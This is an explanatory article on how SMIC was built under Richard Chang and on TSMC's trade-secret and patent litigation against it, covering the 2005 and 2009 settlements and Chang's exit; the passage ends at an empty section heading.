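# SMIC, Richard Chang and TSMC's Trade-Secret Lawsuits as a Precedent for Technology Leakage

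## How did Richard Chang build SMIC, and who worked there?

Richard Chang founded Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Shanghai chipmaker, in 2000. He staffed it partly with engineers from Taiwan, many of them from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest company in the same business. TSMC sued SMIC in the United States in 2003 over patents and trade secrets. According to TSMC (2005), SMIC settled in January 2005 for US$175 million, payable over six years. TSMC sued again in 2006, won a jury verdict on liability in November 2009 and then settled for cash and SMIC shares.

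People still cite the case because SMIC has since become a main target of US export controls, which require government permission to supply certain goods, software, technology or services to foreign buyers. When SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for the Chinese company Huawei in 2023 despite those controls, a retrospective in the Taipei Times revisited the 2009 ruling and the Taiwanese engineers of the early years. SMIC's recruiting also remains in dispute. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators said SMIC had set up a front company, posing as a firm from Samoa, to hire engineers near TSMC's headquarters, according to Fidelity's *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*.

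### Recipes, secrets and skill

A foundry manufactures chips designed by other companies. Foundries sell their work by process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named by a feature size. SMIC's early nodes ran from 0.35 micron down to 0.13 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). The names describe ranges of sizes more than exact measurements. "0.18 micron" also covered 0.17 and 0.16, according to SMIC's *Amendment No. 6 to the Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2004), the prospectus for its first public share sale.

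To make chips at a given node, a factory (a "fab") needs a process flow, the ordered recipe of manufacturing steps, with targets and equipment settings, that turns a blank wafer into chips. Anyone with enough money and the right export licences could buy the machines, but much of the recipe belonged to the chipmaker that had developed it.

A company can protect such a recipe with a patent or as a trade secret. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after filing, in exchange for publishing it. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It does not expire, but its owner cannot stop a rival who develops the same thing independently. Misappropriation means acquiring, using or disclosing another's trade secret by improper means or without permission. Ken (2003), in *TSMC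 sues SMIC for alleged patent infringement*, reported that SMIC held only ten patents in early 2004, all of them in Taiwan, while TSMC executives counted some 5,000 of their own in Taiwan and the United States.

Chipmaking also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and that is hard to write down in full. In a fab, it affects the yield, the percentage of usable chips on each wafer, which dust or a badly tuned machine can lower. *Chip War* (2022), Miller's history of the industry, gives a Cold War example. Soviet exchange students could learn the physics at Stanford, but engineers inside the companies knew how hot to heat a chemical or how long to expose a wafer to light. The Soviet Union later acquired about eight hundred Western machines for lithography and etching, by the CIA's count, but still produced copies of American chips half a decade late. Soviet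 factories were also short of spare parts, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain the delay. SMIC's warnings to investors also suggest that such knowledge matters, since they listed training new staff and recalibrating processes that already worked elsewhere among the things that could delay a new fab.

### From Texas Instruments to Shanghai

Richard Chang, a native of Nanjing who grew up in Taiwan, worked for 20 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. He helped build and manage ten of its fabs and chip operations in the United States, Japan, Singapore, Italy and Taiwan. Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, was also a former Texas Instruments executive. In 1997 Richard Chang joined Worldwide Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (WSMC), a Taiwanese foundry, and was its president from 1998 to 1999.

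TSMC bought WSMC in 2000, and accounts differ on how Richard Chang and Morris Chang parted. Taiwanese industry insiders told Ken that TSMC had bought WSMC without notifying Richard Chang and had then removed him from the top job. They saw the 2003 lawsuit as a result of that feud. According to later Chinese profiles, Morris Chang asked him to stay, but Richard Chang left when he learned that TSMC did not plan to build a fab on the mainland. Either account is hard to reconcile with the career summary in the SMIC prospectus, which ends his presidency of WSMC in 1999 and lists no post at TSMC.

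Chang founded SMIC in April 2000 as a Cayman Islands company with its operations in Shanghai. It began with local political backing and a good deal of foreign private money. The largest early stake belonged to an affiliate of Shanghai Industrial Holdings, whose chairman had been a deputy secretary of the Shanghai government. Goldman Sachs and the American venture-capital firms Walden International and New Enterprise Associates also held shares. By March 2004, investors had put in about US$1.7 billion.

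The Chinese state helped mostly through tax and land. A national policy of June 2000 favoured chipmakers that invested more than 8 billion renminbi (about US$967 million) or worked below 0.25 micron. It entitled SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary to pay no income tax in its first five profitable years and half the normal rate in the next five. The group had no profitable year through the end of 2003, so the tax holiday had probably been worth little by then. The exemption from customs duty and import tax on equipment and materials was probably worth more, because SMIC spent about US$1.67 billion on plant and equipment from 2001 to 2003 and bought nearly all its machines abroad. SMIC also held 50-year rights to its factory land in Shanghai's Zhangjiang High-Tech Park, where it had a preferential electricity supply.

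### Taiwan's fines

Taiwan's government tried to keep Taiwanese money out of ventures like SMIC. In July 2002 the economics minister announced plans to raise the maximum fine for unapproved investment on the mainland to NT$25 million, with up to two years in prison for manufacturers who refused to withdraw, the Taipei Times (2002) reported. Six months later officials penalised venture-capital companies that had invested in SMIC. One of them, Prudence, got part of its funding from the government's own Development Fund, according to the Taipei Times (2003).

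On 31 March 2005, the ministry fined Richard Chang NT$5 million (about US$159,000), ordered him to withdraw his investment within six months and threatened to repeat the fine until he did (Taipei Times, 2005). He replied that he was a US citizen. The ministry argued that he had broken the law when he founded and invested in SMIC because he had held a Taiwan identity card from 2000 to 2002 (Liu, *Punishment won't hurt Taiwan company*, 2005). That July he applied to give up his Taiwan citizenship (Dai, *Taiwan CEO aims to renounce island links*, 2005). In March 2007 the Taipei High Administrative Court ruled in his favour and told the ministry to lift its penalties (Semiconductor Digest, *Taiwan government loses suit against SMIC exec*, 2007).

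The fine that the ministry announced in 2005 and the court struck down in 2007 was NT$5 million. Sung and Lam's *SMIC Chang won in China investment fine settlement* gives the same figure, but other sources differ. China Economic Review's *Mainland chip executive dismisses Taiwan charge* mentions a fine of US$750,000, roughly the NT$25 million maximum, and imprisonment. These penalties were only threatened, and Chang called the threat harassment. Some biographies give NT$15 million and link it to a 2002 order. That figure may be the total of three NT$5 million fines, but that is a guess.

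The rules governed investors, so they did not cover engineers who took jobs in Shanghai.

### Factories and customers

SMIC broke ground on its first fab in August 2000 and ran its first pilot wafers thirteen months later. It qualified its 0.18-micron logic process in December 2001 and began commercial production in January 2002. By the end of 2003, its Shanghai fabs could process 49,000 eight-inch wafers a month, and it had started building three larger fabs in Beijing. In January 2004, it took over a factory in Tianjin from Motorola, paying in shares and warrants.

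Sales went from nothing in 2001 to US$50 million in 2002 and US$366 million in 2003. SMIC also moved quickly to more advanced chips. The 0.18-micron node accounted for under 5% of wafer sales in 2002 and about 35% in the last quarter of 2003. Samsung and Richard Chang's old employer, Texas Instruments, were the two largest customers in 2003, at about 12% of sales each. Other customers included Broadcom, Infineon and Fujitsu. Ken attributed SMIC's success in luring customers from TSMC to prices 60% lower, while SMIC told investors that it competed on technology and service, "rather than solely on price".

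### The staff

Miller writes that "Chang's strategy was simple: do as TSMC had done", a line quoted in SuperSummary's *Chip War*, a study guide to his book. TSMC had begun with many top employees who had worked in Silicon Valley. Most of its early customers were American chip designers, and Taiwan's government supplied financial backing. At SMIC, Richard Chang put foreign-trained engineers next to local recruits. *Chip War* records the company slogan, "one old staffer brings along two new ones".

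It is hard to establish how many of SMIC's early employees came from Taiwan, because the company's staff tables sort them only by function and site. Its prospectus describes more than 2,300 experienced engineers and technicians only as coming "from a variety of countries and regions", many with experience at other international chip companies. SMIC had 122 employees at the end of 2000, too few to fit popular accounts in which hundreds of engineers followed Richard Chang to Shanghai within weeks. It had 1,476 a year later, 3,193 at the end of 2002 and 4,443 at the end of 2003.

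TSMC claimed in its 2003 lawsuit that SMIC had hired away hundreds of its engineers. Even 200 people would equal about 15% of the 1,299 managers and professionals SMIC employed at the end of 2003. But none of the prospectus's biographies of the five executive officers besides Richard Chang lists a job at TSMC. The chief operating officer, Marco Mora, had worked at WSMC and at Texas Instruments in Italy. The chief technology officer had run Texas Instruments in Japan, and the head of marketing came from Toshiba. Chang seems to have drawn his senior team largely from his earlier career, so the TSMC recruits were presumably in less senior jobs, closer to the manufacturing.

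SMIC offered recruits quarterly bonuses and, for families, housing benefits and schooling. Overseas staff got medical insurance, and Richard Chang, a devout Christian, persuaded the local authorities to let him build a church for them near the factory. Stock options were probably the main attraction. Some options outstanding at the end of 2003 let employees buy shares at half a US cent each, and the planned price in the 2004 share sale worked out at 31 to 35 cents. At that price, employees with the cheapest options stood to make more than sixty times what they paid for the shares.

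The local staff learned partly in classrooms. SMIC's engineers averaged 40 hours of training in 2003, and its technicians could take degrees through Shanghai University and Fudan University. But they learned mostly on the production line. SMIC deliberately started its new fabs on commodity memory chips, which require tight process control and so expose faults early. It could sell these chips through distributors without waiting for a customer's order, while its crews practised at full volume. Commodity memory fell from 73.7% of sales in January 2003 to 7.0% by December, as SMIC moved trained staff and tuned machines to better-paid work.

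### Where the technology came from

Most of SMIC's known sources of technology were lawful. It bought machines from the leading suppliers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Some of this equipment needed export licences, but SMIC reported no major difficulties or delays in getting what it wanted.

SMIC also licensed whole processes. Chartered Semiconductor, a Singapore foundry, supplied a 0.18-micron process for logic chips, which perform computations. For memory chips, SMIC had licences from Toshiba (0.21 and 0.15 micron), Fujitsu (0.22 and 0.18 micron) and Infineon (0.14 and 0.11 micron). Some partners let SMIC use their technology only on wafers it made for them. Motorola provided patents and process technology along with the Tianjin factory. SMIC spent a comparatively modest US$79 million on its own research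 over three years.

Hiring a rival's engineers is also lawful, and they bring their general skill with them. Talent leakage usually means the loss of know-how to a rival when experienced staff move there, whether or not they take documents or break a law. In *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, Tiffert counts SMIC among the main beneficiaries of a long Chinese effort that hired expatriates and pursued foreign trade secrets "both legally and illicitly". This describes a national policy and doesn't establish whether any particular engineer acted lawfully.

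TSMC alleged that some recruits had brought its documents with them. It first went to court in Taiwan in January 2002. Without hearing SMIC, the Hsinchu District Court issued a provisional order that barred SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary from improperly recruiting certain categories of TSMC staff or getting them to divulge secrets. According to SMIC, the court also noted that the law already forbade such acts and that TSMC had not yet offered enough proof. SMIC did not challenge the order and told investors that it had not affected operations. SMIC's headcount more than doubled in 2002.

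## What did TSMC accuse SMIC of copying, and what did the 2005 settlement change?

TSMC's case began with the emails of one manager, Liu Yun-chien, who also went by Katy Liu. The Taipei Times reported in March 2002 that, according to Taiwanese investigators, she had sent eleven messages containing classified chip technology to a senior SMIC officer between November 2000 and January 2001, and had asked the officer to pass the material to someone called "Michael". TSMC went to the police in January 2001. The next month Liu joined SMIC as a senior consultant. Prosecutors took over the case only in March 2002, after she had returned to her job in Shanghai from a holiday in Taiwan. Richard Chang denied that SMIC was involved or had used stolen secrets, and offered to help the investigation.

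Investigators believed that the emails concerned production on 12-inch wafers, then the most advanced size, but TSMC denied this. SMIC would have had little immediate use for such material, since it said it began pilot production on 12-inch wafers only in July 2004. TSMC said in its later American lawsuit, *Complaint; Demand for Jury Trial* (2003), that Taiwan had indicted Liu for disclosing process flows, the layout of a fab and operating information. It also alleged that SMIC still employed her in Beijing after falsely claiming to have let her go. It is unclear how her prosecution ended.

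On 14 May 2002, the Hsinchu District Court issued its provisional order on hiring and secrets against SMIC and Richard Chang. TSMC later accused them of ignoring it. But the order had no force outside Taiwan, as SMIC pointed out in its prospectus, *Form F-1 Amendment No. 6*, citing TSMC's own complaint. SMIC therefore had little reason to spend money fighting the order, so its failure to do so is weak evidence of guilt. The order was also of limited use to TSMC because SMIC's fabs and most of its staff were in Shanghai.

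### The American complaint

On 19 December 2003 TSMC sued SMIC in the federal court for Northern California. TSMC's American sales company and WaferTech, an affiliated foundry in Washington State, joined the suit. TSMC's lawyer, Jeffrey Chanin, later told a reporter for a California legal newspaper that such a suit was unusual because most of the conduct had taken place overseas (Sandburg, 2005). He justified it by saying that both companies looked to California for business.

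The complaint contained eight claims. Five alleged that SMIC had infringed TSMC's patents, which TSMC could try to show by examining SMIC's chips, without proving who had taken what from whom. The other three concerned trade secrets and unfair competition:

- One alleged misappropriation of trade secrets.
- Another relied on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The two American affiliates argued that the Act let them enforce an international treaty against unfair competition. China had acknowledged in 1992 that the treaty covered trade secrets.
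- The last relied on California's law against unfair business practices. It accused SMIC of breaking the state's trade-secret law and the Economic Espionage Act, a federal criminal statute.

TSMC wanted damages, the return of its documents and an order to stop SMIC from using TSMC's trade secrets. It also asked the court to hold SMIC's proceeds from the alleged theft until the case was over.

According to the complaint, SMIC had recruited "over 140 personnel" from TSMC and its affiliates, ranging from senior managers to process engineers on the production line. In its press release three days later, TSMC (2003) counted over 100 TSMC employees. The affiliates, which included a Singapore joint venture, may account for the difference. Neither figure supports the "hundreds" of engineers that some accounts attribute to the lawsuit. Even 140 people would have been at most 11% of SMIC's managers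 and professionals at the end of 2003.

Two analysts told the Taipei Times that TSMC mainly wanted to slow the loss of its engineers, because SMIC was too small to threaten its market position. SMIC said at the time that it had not received notice of the suit and that it always respected others' intellectual property.

### "Sorry for the long list"

The most specific evidence in the complaint was Exhibit A, an email that prosecutors in Hsinchu had seized. It was signed "Marco", apparently Marco Mora, SMIC's chief operating officer. TSMC described the sender as a corporate officer of SMIC and the recipient, evidently Katy Liu, as a woman who still worked for TSMC.

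The sender had heard from "Richard" that she was coming to Shanghai to help interview applicants. He asked her to "pull-out" information from WSMC and TSMC, and suggested that she get help from her own people. He wanted six detailed process flows:

- 0.35-micron logic
- 0.28-micron read-only memory
- 0.25-micron static memory, which holds data as long as the power is on
- 0.25-micron logic
- 0.22-micron logic
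- 0.18-micron logic

The email marks only the last three as TSMC's. The others may have come from WSMC, Richard Chang's old company, which TSMC had bought. If so, the sender was partly asking for recipes that his former colleagues had used, though they belonged to TSMC.

For each flow he wanted the process targets and the types of equipment, which would have been much more useful than a bare list of steps. Making a chip takes thousands of steps, such as depositing a film, printing a pattern on it and implanting charged atoms in the silicon. A target is the result that a step should produce, such as the thickness of a film. Engineers who have the targets can start close to a recipe that works. Otherwise they have to process test wafers, measure them, change the settings and try again, and an error at one step may show up only many steps later. A new company could also use the equipment types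 to decide which machines to buy.

TSMC made a similar argument about a 0.13-micron process in an unrelated criminal case in 2026. According to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *刑事裁定* (a criminal ruling), TSMC argued that a rival with the data could copy its successes, learn faster and enter the market sooner. But even a complete process flow would not have replaced tacit knowledge. The email also asked for training material for newly hired engineers, which suggests that the sender knew this.

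Exhibit A is good evidence that someone at SMIC asked for TSMC's recipes. It is weaker evidence against Richard Chang, because the sender mentions him only as the source of the news about Liu's visit. It also doesn't show what Liu sent in reply or what SMIC did with it.

### Witnesses and a chip

TSMC tried to fill that gap in March 2004 with sworn statements from former SMIC employees. It was responding to SMIC's February request that the federal court dismiss the trade-secret claims. One former employee, identified only as Doe 1, estimated that SMIC had copied 90% of its 0.18-micron logic process flow from TSMC. Doe 1 also said that colleagues used TSMC information openly and that SMIC kept it on central computers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chip rivals step up their court battle*.

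Another witness, Willy Luo, worked at SMIC from July 2002 to September 2003. He said staff called TSMC's process "BKM1", for "best known method one", and that his section manager told him he could write "BKM1" in documents but must not identify it as TSMC's recipe. Chipmakers commonly use "best known method" for any preferred procedure, so the label alone proves little. If Luo's account is right, the instruction to hide the recipe's origin would be more damaging.

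Other former employees described papers and chip photographs with the TSMC logo, and other papers from which someone seemed to have removed the logo. A TSMC manager alleged that SMIC offered recruits 50,000 shares and 50,000 options, or 80,000 of each for senior staff, and expected them to bring "presents" of technical information.

The 90% figure was one anonymous person's estimate for a single process, so it does not mean that SMIC had copied 90% of its technology.

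TSMC also examined a chip that SMIC had made for the American company Broadcom. It reported striking similarities to its own chips and little resemblance to one from Chartered, the only known licensor of SMIC's 0.18-micron logic process. TSMC meant the comparison to rule out the innocent explanation that SMIC's process looked as it did because it came from Chartered. But SMIC could also have changed the licensed process, or learned from TSMC chips that it bought and took apart, which is generally lawful. Similar features in a finished chip also don't prove that the recipes were identical. The comparison is more persuasive alongside the witnesses' accounts than alone, but TSMC did the analysis itself.

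SMIC qualified its 0.18-micron process only three months after its first pilot wafers. Stolen process flows could explain that speed, but so could the Chartered licence and experienced staff.

SMIC denied the allegations. The Register (2004) reported that SMIC called the filing "premature" and accused TSMC of a smear campaign and "unfair and bullying tactics". Earlier, according to TSMC, SMIC's chief financial officer had said that the trade-secret suit was without merit and then retracted the claim. SMIC's prospectus confirms only that an officer had made an "inaccurate statement" about the litigation at a press conference. The companies settled in 2005 without a jury hearing any of this evidence or SMIC's lawyers cross-examining the witnesses at a trial.

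### State court and the threat to imports

On 21 April 2004 the federal judge dismissed the three claims about trade secrets and unfair competition without a hearing, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SMIC wins first round in suit* (2004). The ruling was about which court should hear them. Patent cases belong in federal court, but trade secrets were then mostly a matter of state law, and Congress gave companies a general right to sue over them in federal court only in 2016. A federal judge may hear state claims alongside a related federal claim but can decline if the state claims dominate the case. TSMC (2004) reported that the judge found the trade-secret claims "substantially predominate[d] over the patent claims" and did not address their merits.

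The patent claims stayed where they were. TSMC took its trade-secret claims to a California state court that summer, Meland (2004) reported in *TSMC Refiles Trade-Secret Suit Vs. Mainland Foundry*. It sued SMIC and one individual in Alameda County.

On 18 August 2004 TSMC also complained to the US International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that can block imports involving unfair competition. TSMC alleged theft of trade secrets and infringement of three more patents. According to the Federal Register (2004) notice, it wanted a permanent exclusion order, under which customs officers would stop the offending SMIC chips at the border, and an order against their sale inside the United States. To win on trade secrets, TSMC would have had to show that the theft threatened to destroy or substantially injure an American industry, so WaferTech's American factory was useful to its case.

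The ITC cannot award damages, but an import ban could have hurt SMIC more than a fine, because American customers unable to bring their chips into the country would have had reason to choose another foundry. The ITC had scheduled a hearing for 15 June 2005, less than five months after the companies settled. It closed the investigation in April because of the settlement, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of a Commission Determination Not to Review an Initial Determination* (2005).

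### What SMIC paid for

SMIC agreed to pay TSMC US$175 million in TSMC and SMIC's *Settlement Agreement* (2005), dated 30 January 2005, in which it "neither admits nor denies liability". It owed US$30 million a year for five years and US$25 million in the sixth. Some accounts wrongly say that a court "ordered" the payment.

The annual payment was about 3% of SMIC's 2004 revenue of US$974.7 million. *TSMC, SMIC settle patent disputes under hefty compensation term* (LPM, 2005) reports that a Citigroup analyst had predicted a settlement of at least US$730 million. TSMC had just started production at its own factory on the mainland, so it had business in China to protect. Industry observers therefore speculated that concern in Beijing had hastened the deal.

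The settlement money is also a poor measure of what the alleged theft was worth, because it paid for patent rights as well. Each company licensed the other's patents until 31 December 2010. The agreement assigned US$20 million to the period before the settlement and let each company decide how to account for the rest.

SMIC got no licence to TSMC's trade secrets. What it got was a promise that TSMC would not sue over certain uses of them, and the promise depended on the process node:

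| | 0.15 micron and larger | 0.13 micron and smaller |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC information that SMIC already had | SMIC could keep using it in existing processes without being sued | SMIC had until 31 July 2005 to remove it |
| After that date | The promise continued unless SMIC broke key terms | TSMC could inspect SMIC's process documents and sue |

The settlement let SMIC keep selling chips made with the 0.18-micron process at the centre of the 2004 evidence, even if Doe 1's estimate was right. TSMC had in effect given up on recovering the older recipes and was trying to keep its information out of the newer ones.

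To police this, SMIC had to make reasonable efforts to find and return every document that might contain TSMC information. It also had to deposit records of its own processes with a third party, where TSMC's outside lawyers and experts could inspect them. SMIC could no longer advertise its processes as "TSMC compatible" or "TSMC-like".

The limits on hiring were looser. SMIC promised not to approach TSMC's employees or seek TSMC information from them, but it could still hire those who answered a general advertisement. TSMC could demand its documents back, but the agreement's definition of protected information left out the general knowledge, skill and experience that former employees carried in their "unaided memories".

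### Room for a second suit

TSMC dropped its claims against SMIC without prejudice, so it could file them again. Chanin told Sandburg that this was unusual in trade-secret cases, where a settlement normally ends the claims for good.

If SMIC broke the agreement, the two companies first had to meet and try to resolve the dispute. If that failed, TSMC could revive its old claims in California or at the ITC. The penalties were heavier for some breaches, including missing a payment, disclosing TSMC information, or using that information at 0.13 micron or below after the deadline. In those cases, SMIC would lose its patent licence and its protection from suit, backdated to the day of the breach, and would owe all remaining instalments at once.

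SMIC also gave up a defence that might have blocked a new case. In 2002 California's Supreme Court had ruled, in a dispute between the software companies Cadence and Avant!, that repeated use of a stolen secret is part of a single claim, which arises when the theft first occurs. A company that settled over the original theft could therefore lose the right to sue over later use. SMIC agreed not to argue that the settlement barred a new claim in this way. It also accepted that a California judgment would be enforceable against it in China.

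Under these terms, returning the documents mattered as much as the payments. TSMC sued again in 2006. TSMC (2007) reported that a California court found the next year that TSMC was likely to prove SMIC had broken its promise to return them.

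## Why did TSMC sue again, and what did it win in 2009?

TSMC filed its second suit on 25 August 2006, in the Alameda County court where it had brought its trade-secret claims two years earlier. Its American sales company and WaferTech again joined as plaintiffs, the Taipei Times (2006) reported. They sued SMIC and its subsidiaries in Shanghai, Beijing and the United States, and asked for damages and an injunction.

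TSMC claimed that SMIC had kept TSMC information and built it into its processes of 0.13 micron and smaller, though SMIC had promised to remove it from those processes by 31 July 2005. LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, a record of the trial, quotes TSMC's complaint as alleging "massive corporate espionage" and copying "typographical error for typographical error". Shared typing errors would be strong evidence that someone had copied a document, because two engineering teams can arrive separately at the same temperature for a step but are unlikely to make the same spelling mistakes. The errors would not show how much the document's contents were worth.

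TSMC also argued that, under the settlement's penalties, the breach had ended SMIC's patent licence and its protection from lawsuits over the older, larger processes.

### SMIC's answer

SMIC replied that it had complied with the settlement and was "very shocked", according to Semiconductor Digest's *TSMC reloads lawsuit vs. SMIC* (2006). In September it filed a cross-complaint against TSMC in the same case, seeking damages for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that every contract carries under California law.

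In a statement on the cross-complaint, SMIC said that TSMC had not complained for more than 17 months after the settlement. TSMC first objected in July 2006, just after SMIC had met several business and technical milestones. SMIC accused TSMC of refusing to negotiate in good faith and of using the suit to disrupt its business and scare its customers. A Beijing analyst said in China Daily's *Chip makers file competing lawsuits* (2006) that TSMC was worried about SMIC's growth. At the time, TSMC held 50% of the foundry market and SMIC held 7%.

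TSMC's 17 months of silence are less significant than they seem because SMIC's deadline for removing the information fell six months into that period. TSMC was therefore silent for only about a year after it could first complain of a missed deadline. SMIC's progress may have given TSMC a commercial motive to sue, but it could equally have made TSMC suspicious. TSMC's motive has no bearing on whether SMIC kept the documents.

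SMIC also argued that TSMC had tricked it into signing the 2005 settlement. A state judge rejected this argument in February 2009 (Coe, 2009, *SMIC Not Defrauded In TSMC Deal Dispute*).

Meanwhile, SMIC had sued TSMC for unfair competition in the Beijing High Court in November 2006. It accused TSMC of deliberately spreading false and misleading statements to damage its reputation, and wanted a public apology and compensation, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SMIC sues TSMC over unfair competition*. The court ruled against SMIC in June 2009, and SMIC appealed to the Supreme People's Court. Bias is an unlikely explanation for the defeat, since SMIC was the local company. But the case concerned TSMC's public statements, so the ruling was not a finding that SMIC had stolen anything.

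### Why the court let production continue

TSMC asked the Alameda court for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side until the trial. The court ruled on 7 September 2007. According to a summary by TSMC, it found a "significant likelihood" that TSMC would win on breach of contract. It also found it probable that SMIC still held TSMC information and was using it at 0.13 micron and below. Even so, the court refused to stop SMIC from using it, for four reasons:

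- An injunction would almost certainly have required continuing document searches and repeated compliance hearings for the next 12 to 16 months.
- TSMC could recover the value of any lost sales after the trial, so that harm was not irreparable.
- TSMC had not shown that SMIC was giving away its assets or about to go bankrupt, so there would be someone to collect from.
- If the injunction turned out to be a mistake, SMIC, much the smaller company, would suffer severely in cash flow, customer relationships and reputation.

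The court was stricter about disclosure, ordering SMIC to notify TSMC and give it a chance to object before passing certain listed items to outside partners. The difference makes sense because damages can make up for lost sales but can't make a secret confidential again. Disclosure was a real risk because SMIC was then managing factories in Chengdu and Wuhan for government-owned companies.

Both companies had expected a trial in 2008, but it began only in September 2009. The delay hurt TSMC because SMIC came to rely more on the disputed range of processes in the meantime. Excluding memory chips, the share of SMIC's wafer revenue from processes of 0.13 micron and below rose from 38.2% in 2008 to 47.5% in 2009, according to its *Announcement of 2009 Annual Results* (2010). Not all of those sales would have depended on TSMC's information, but an injunction could have put a large part of SMIC's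 business at risk.

### The trial

Twelve days before the trial, the companies were in court over charges of destroyed evidence. Beyer (2009), in *Tech Companies Battle Over Charges of Destroyed Evidence*, wrote that TSMC had been close to securing "crippling sanctions" against SMIC. The case still went to a jury, so the judge evidently did not punish SMIC by ruling against it without a trial. It is unclear whether the judge imposed a milder sanction, such as telling jurors they could hold missing documents against SMIC.

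The trial opened on 8 September 2009 and had two phases. The jury would first decide whether SMIC was liable and then, if it was, how much it owed. On 3 November (4 November in Shanghai) the jury found for TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims.

This was a much stronger result than any TSMC had obtained before. No jury had heard its evidence in 2005, and the 2007 order was only a forecast. This time SMIC called its own witnesses and still lost on 61 of 65 items. But TSMC chose which items to present, and they may not have been equally valuable. A civil jury also needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not.

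The damages phase was due to start that Thursday. TSMC wanted more than US$1 billion, close to SMIC's entire 2009 sales of US$1.07 billion. One of TSMC's expert witnesses had estimated the harm at about that amount, according to China Economic Review's *Taiwan semiconductor firm wins legal battle with mainland rival*. *SMIC Stole Taiwan Semiconductor Trade Secrets* (Davis, 2009) mentioned more than US$2 billion. Industry executives told Liu (2009), in *TSMC Wins Case on Chinese Rival SMIC in U.S. Court*, to expect between US$1 billion and US$3 billion, but the jury never awarded any of these amounts.

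Taiwan Today's *TSMC wins patent suit* (2009) reported that TSMC had also asked for a permanent injunction against US sales of wafers made with the disputed technology. The request may have worried SMIC as much as the damages, because North American customers brought in 59% of its revenue that year.

*Chipmaker Wins $200 Million Deal* (Levey, 2009) reported that the companies settled on Monday 9 November, while the damages phase was still under way. Both had reasons to settle. According to Computertrends, one analyst thought that damages of US$1 billion could force SMIC to look for a buyer. TSMC faced a possible appeal, the undecided cross-complaint and the difficulty of collecting a very large sum from a company that was losing money.

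### What SMIC paid

SMIC had already paid US$135 million of the US$175 million it owed under the first settlement. This fits SMIC's mid-2008 accounts on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's disclosure site, which list US$70 million still to pay. Two more half-yearly payments of US$15 million would have left US$40 million by November 2009. The new agreement cancelled that balance and added US$200 million:

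| Cash | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Paid under the 2005 settlement | 135 |
| Added by the 2009 settlement | 200 |
| Total for both settlements | 335 |
| Original 2005 obligation | 175 |
| Net addition | 160 |

SMIC paid US$15 million on signing. It owed another US$15 million by the end of 2009, US$80 million in 2010 and US$30 million in each of the next three years. SMIC could afford these payments. Its operations generated US$283.6 million in cash in 2009, and it planned to spend about US$335 million on plant and equipment in 2010.

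SMIC also agreed to give TSMC 1,789,493,218 new shares, equal to 8.00% of its existing shares or 7.41% of the total after the issue, according to SMIC's *Issue of Shares, Warrant and Warrant Shares Under the General Mandate* (2009). TSMC would also get a warrant giving it the right to buy 695,914,030 more shares at HK$1.30 each within three years. Using the whole warrant would bring TSMC's stake to exactly 10.00%, which is why some accounts give that figure. Those accounts are misleading when they say SMIC handed over 10% of its stock, because TSMC would have had to pay for the warrant shares.

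SMIC's shares had closed at HK$0.38 on 3 November, before their Hong Kong trading stopped for a week. At that price the new shares were worth HK$680 million, or about US$88 million. The warrant was worth little at the time because its exercise price was more than three times the market price.

The cash and shares together came to about US$288 million, or US$248 million after subtracting the cancelled balance. TSMC therefore settled for about a quarter of what it had sought, and SMIC could pay most of the cash over four years. SMIC's *Annual Report of Foreign Private Issuers* lists an operating charge of US$269.6 million for the settlement, which is broadly consistent with these totals.

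### What SMIC could keep

The companies also agreed to a stipulated judgment, which the two sides negotiate and the court then enters. Most public information about its terms comes from the companies' own statements. TSMC (2009) said the outcome gave "full protection" to its trade secrets in SMIC's possession. On the same day, SMIC (2009) said it could continue to use the disputed trade secrets and technology, subject to confidentiality restrictions, because TSMC had promised not to sue.

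Both statements can be true if "protection" means keeping the secrets from spreading further. SMIC had to return or destroy certain information and keep other information confidential, but it could go on using the secrets already in its processes, even though a jury had just found that it had misappropriated them. In this respect SMIC did better than in 2005, when it had to remove TSMC's information from its newer processes.

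SMIC lost its patent licence, however. The companies ended their 2005 cross-licence about a year early, and their promises not to sue did not cover patents.

The penalty for another breach was also much heavier. If SMIC seriously breached the agreement and did not fix the breach within 30 days of a warning, it would owe US$44 million plus 5% of its foundry revenue from processes of 90 nanometres and larger for 20 years. Nearly all its revenue came from such processes in 2009, so at that year's sales the total would have been about US$1.1 billion, roughly what TSMC had asked for at trial. TSMC could claim damages as well.

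SMIC told customers to expect no disruption, and its results suggest there was none. Its factories ran at 91.5% of capacity in the last quarter of 2009. Sales for the year fell 20.9%, but the global downturn, which had begun a year before the verdict, seems a better explanation than the lawsuit.

### Richard Chang's exit

Richard Chang resigned as chief executive on the day of the settlement. SMIC did not mention the lawsuit in its announcement and said that he was leaving "to pursue other personal interests". It appointed David N.K. Wang, a former executive of the equipment maker Applied Materials, to replace him.

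The timing strongly suggests that the verdict contributed to Chang's departure, but SMIC's finances had already weakened his position. China Daily presented his departure as part of a restructuring after two years of losses, including US$69.3 million in the third quarter of 2009. Unnamed sources cited in Taiwan Today's *TSMC settles lawsuit with SMIC* (2009) blamed both the suit and losses of US$800 million over seven years. That figure is plausible, since SMIC's accumulated losses were US$748.5 million at the end of 2008. They reached US$1.71 billion a year later, and the settlement accounts for only about a third of the increase.

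SMIC's shareholders had also changed. Datang, a Chinese state-owned telecommunications group, had bought 16.6% of the company in December 2008 and gained the right to nominate two directors. Shanghai Industrial, linked to the city government, held another 10%. These shareholders could have pressed for a new chief executive, but there is no direct evidence that they did. SMIC had a successor ready within a week of the verdict, which suggests that the board may have been considering a change for some time. Richard Chang stayed on as an adviser.

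The verdict probably decided when he left, while the losses made it hard for him to stay.

### Taiwan and the shares

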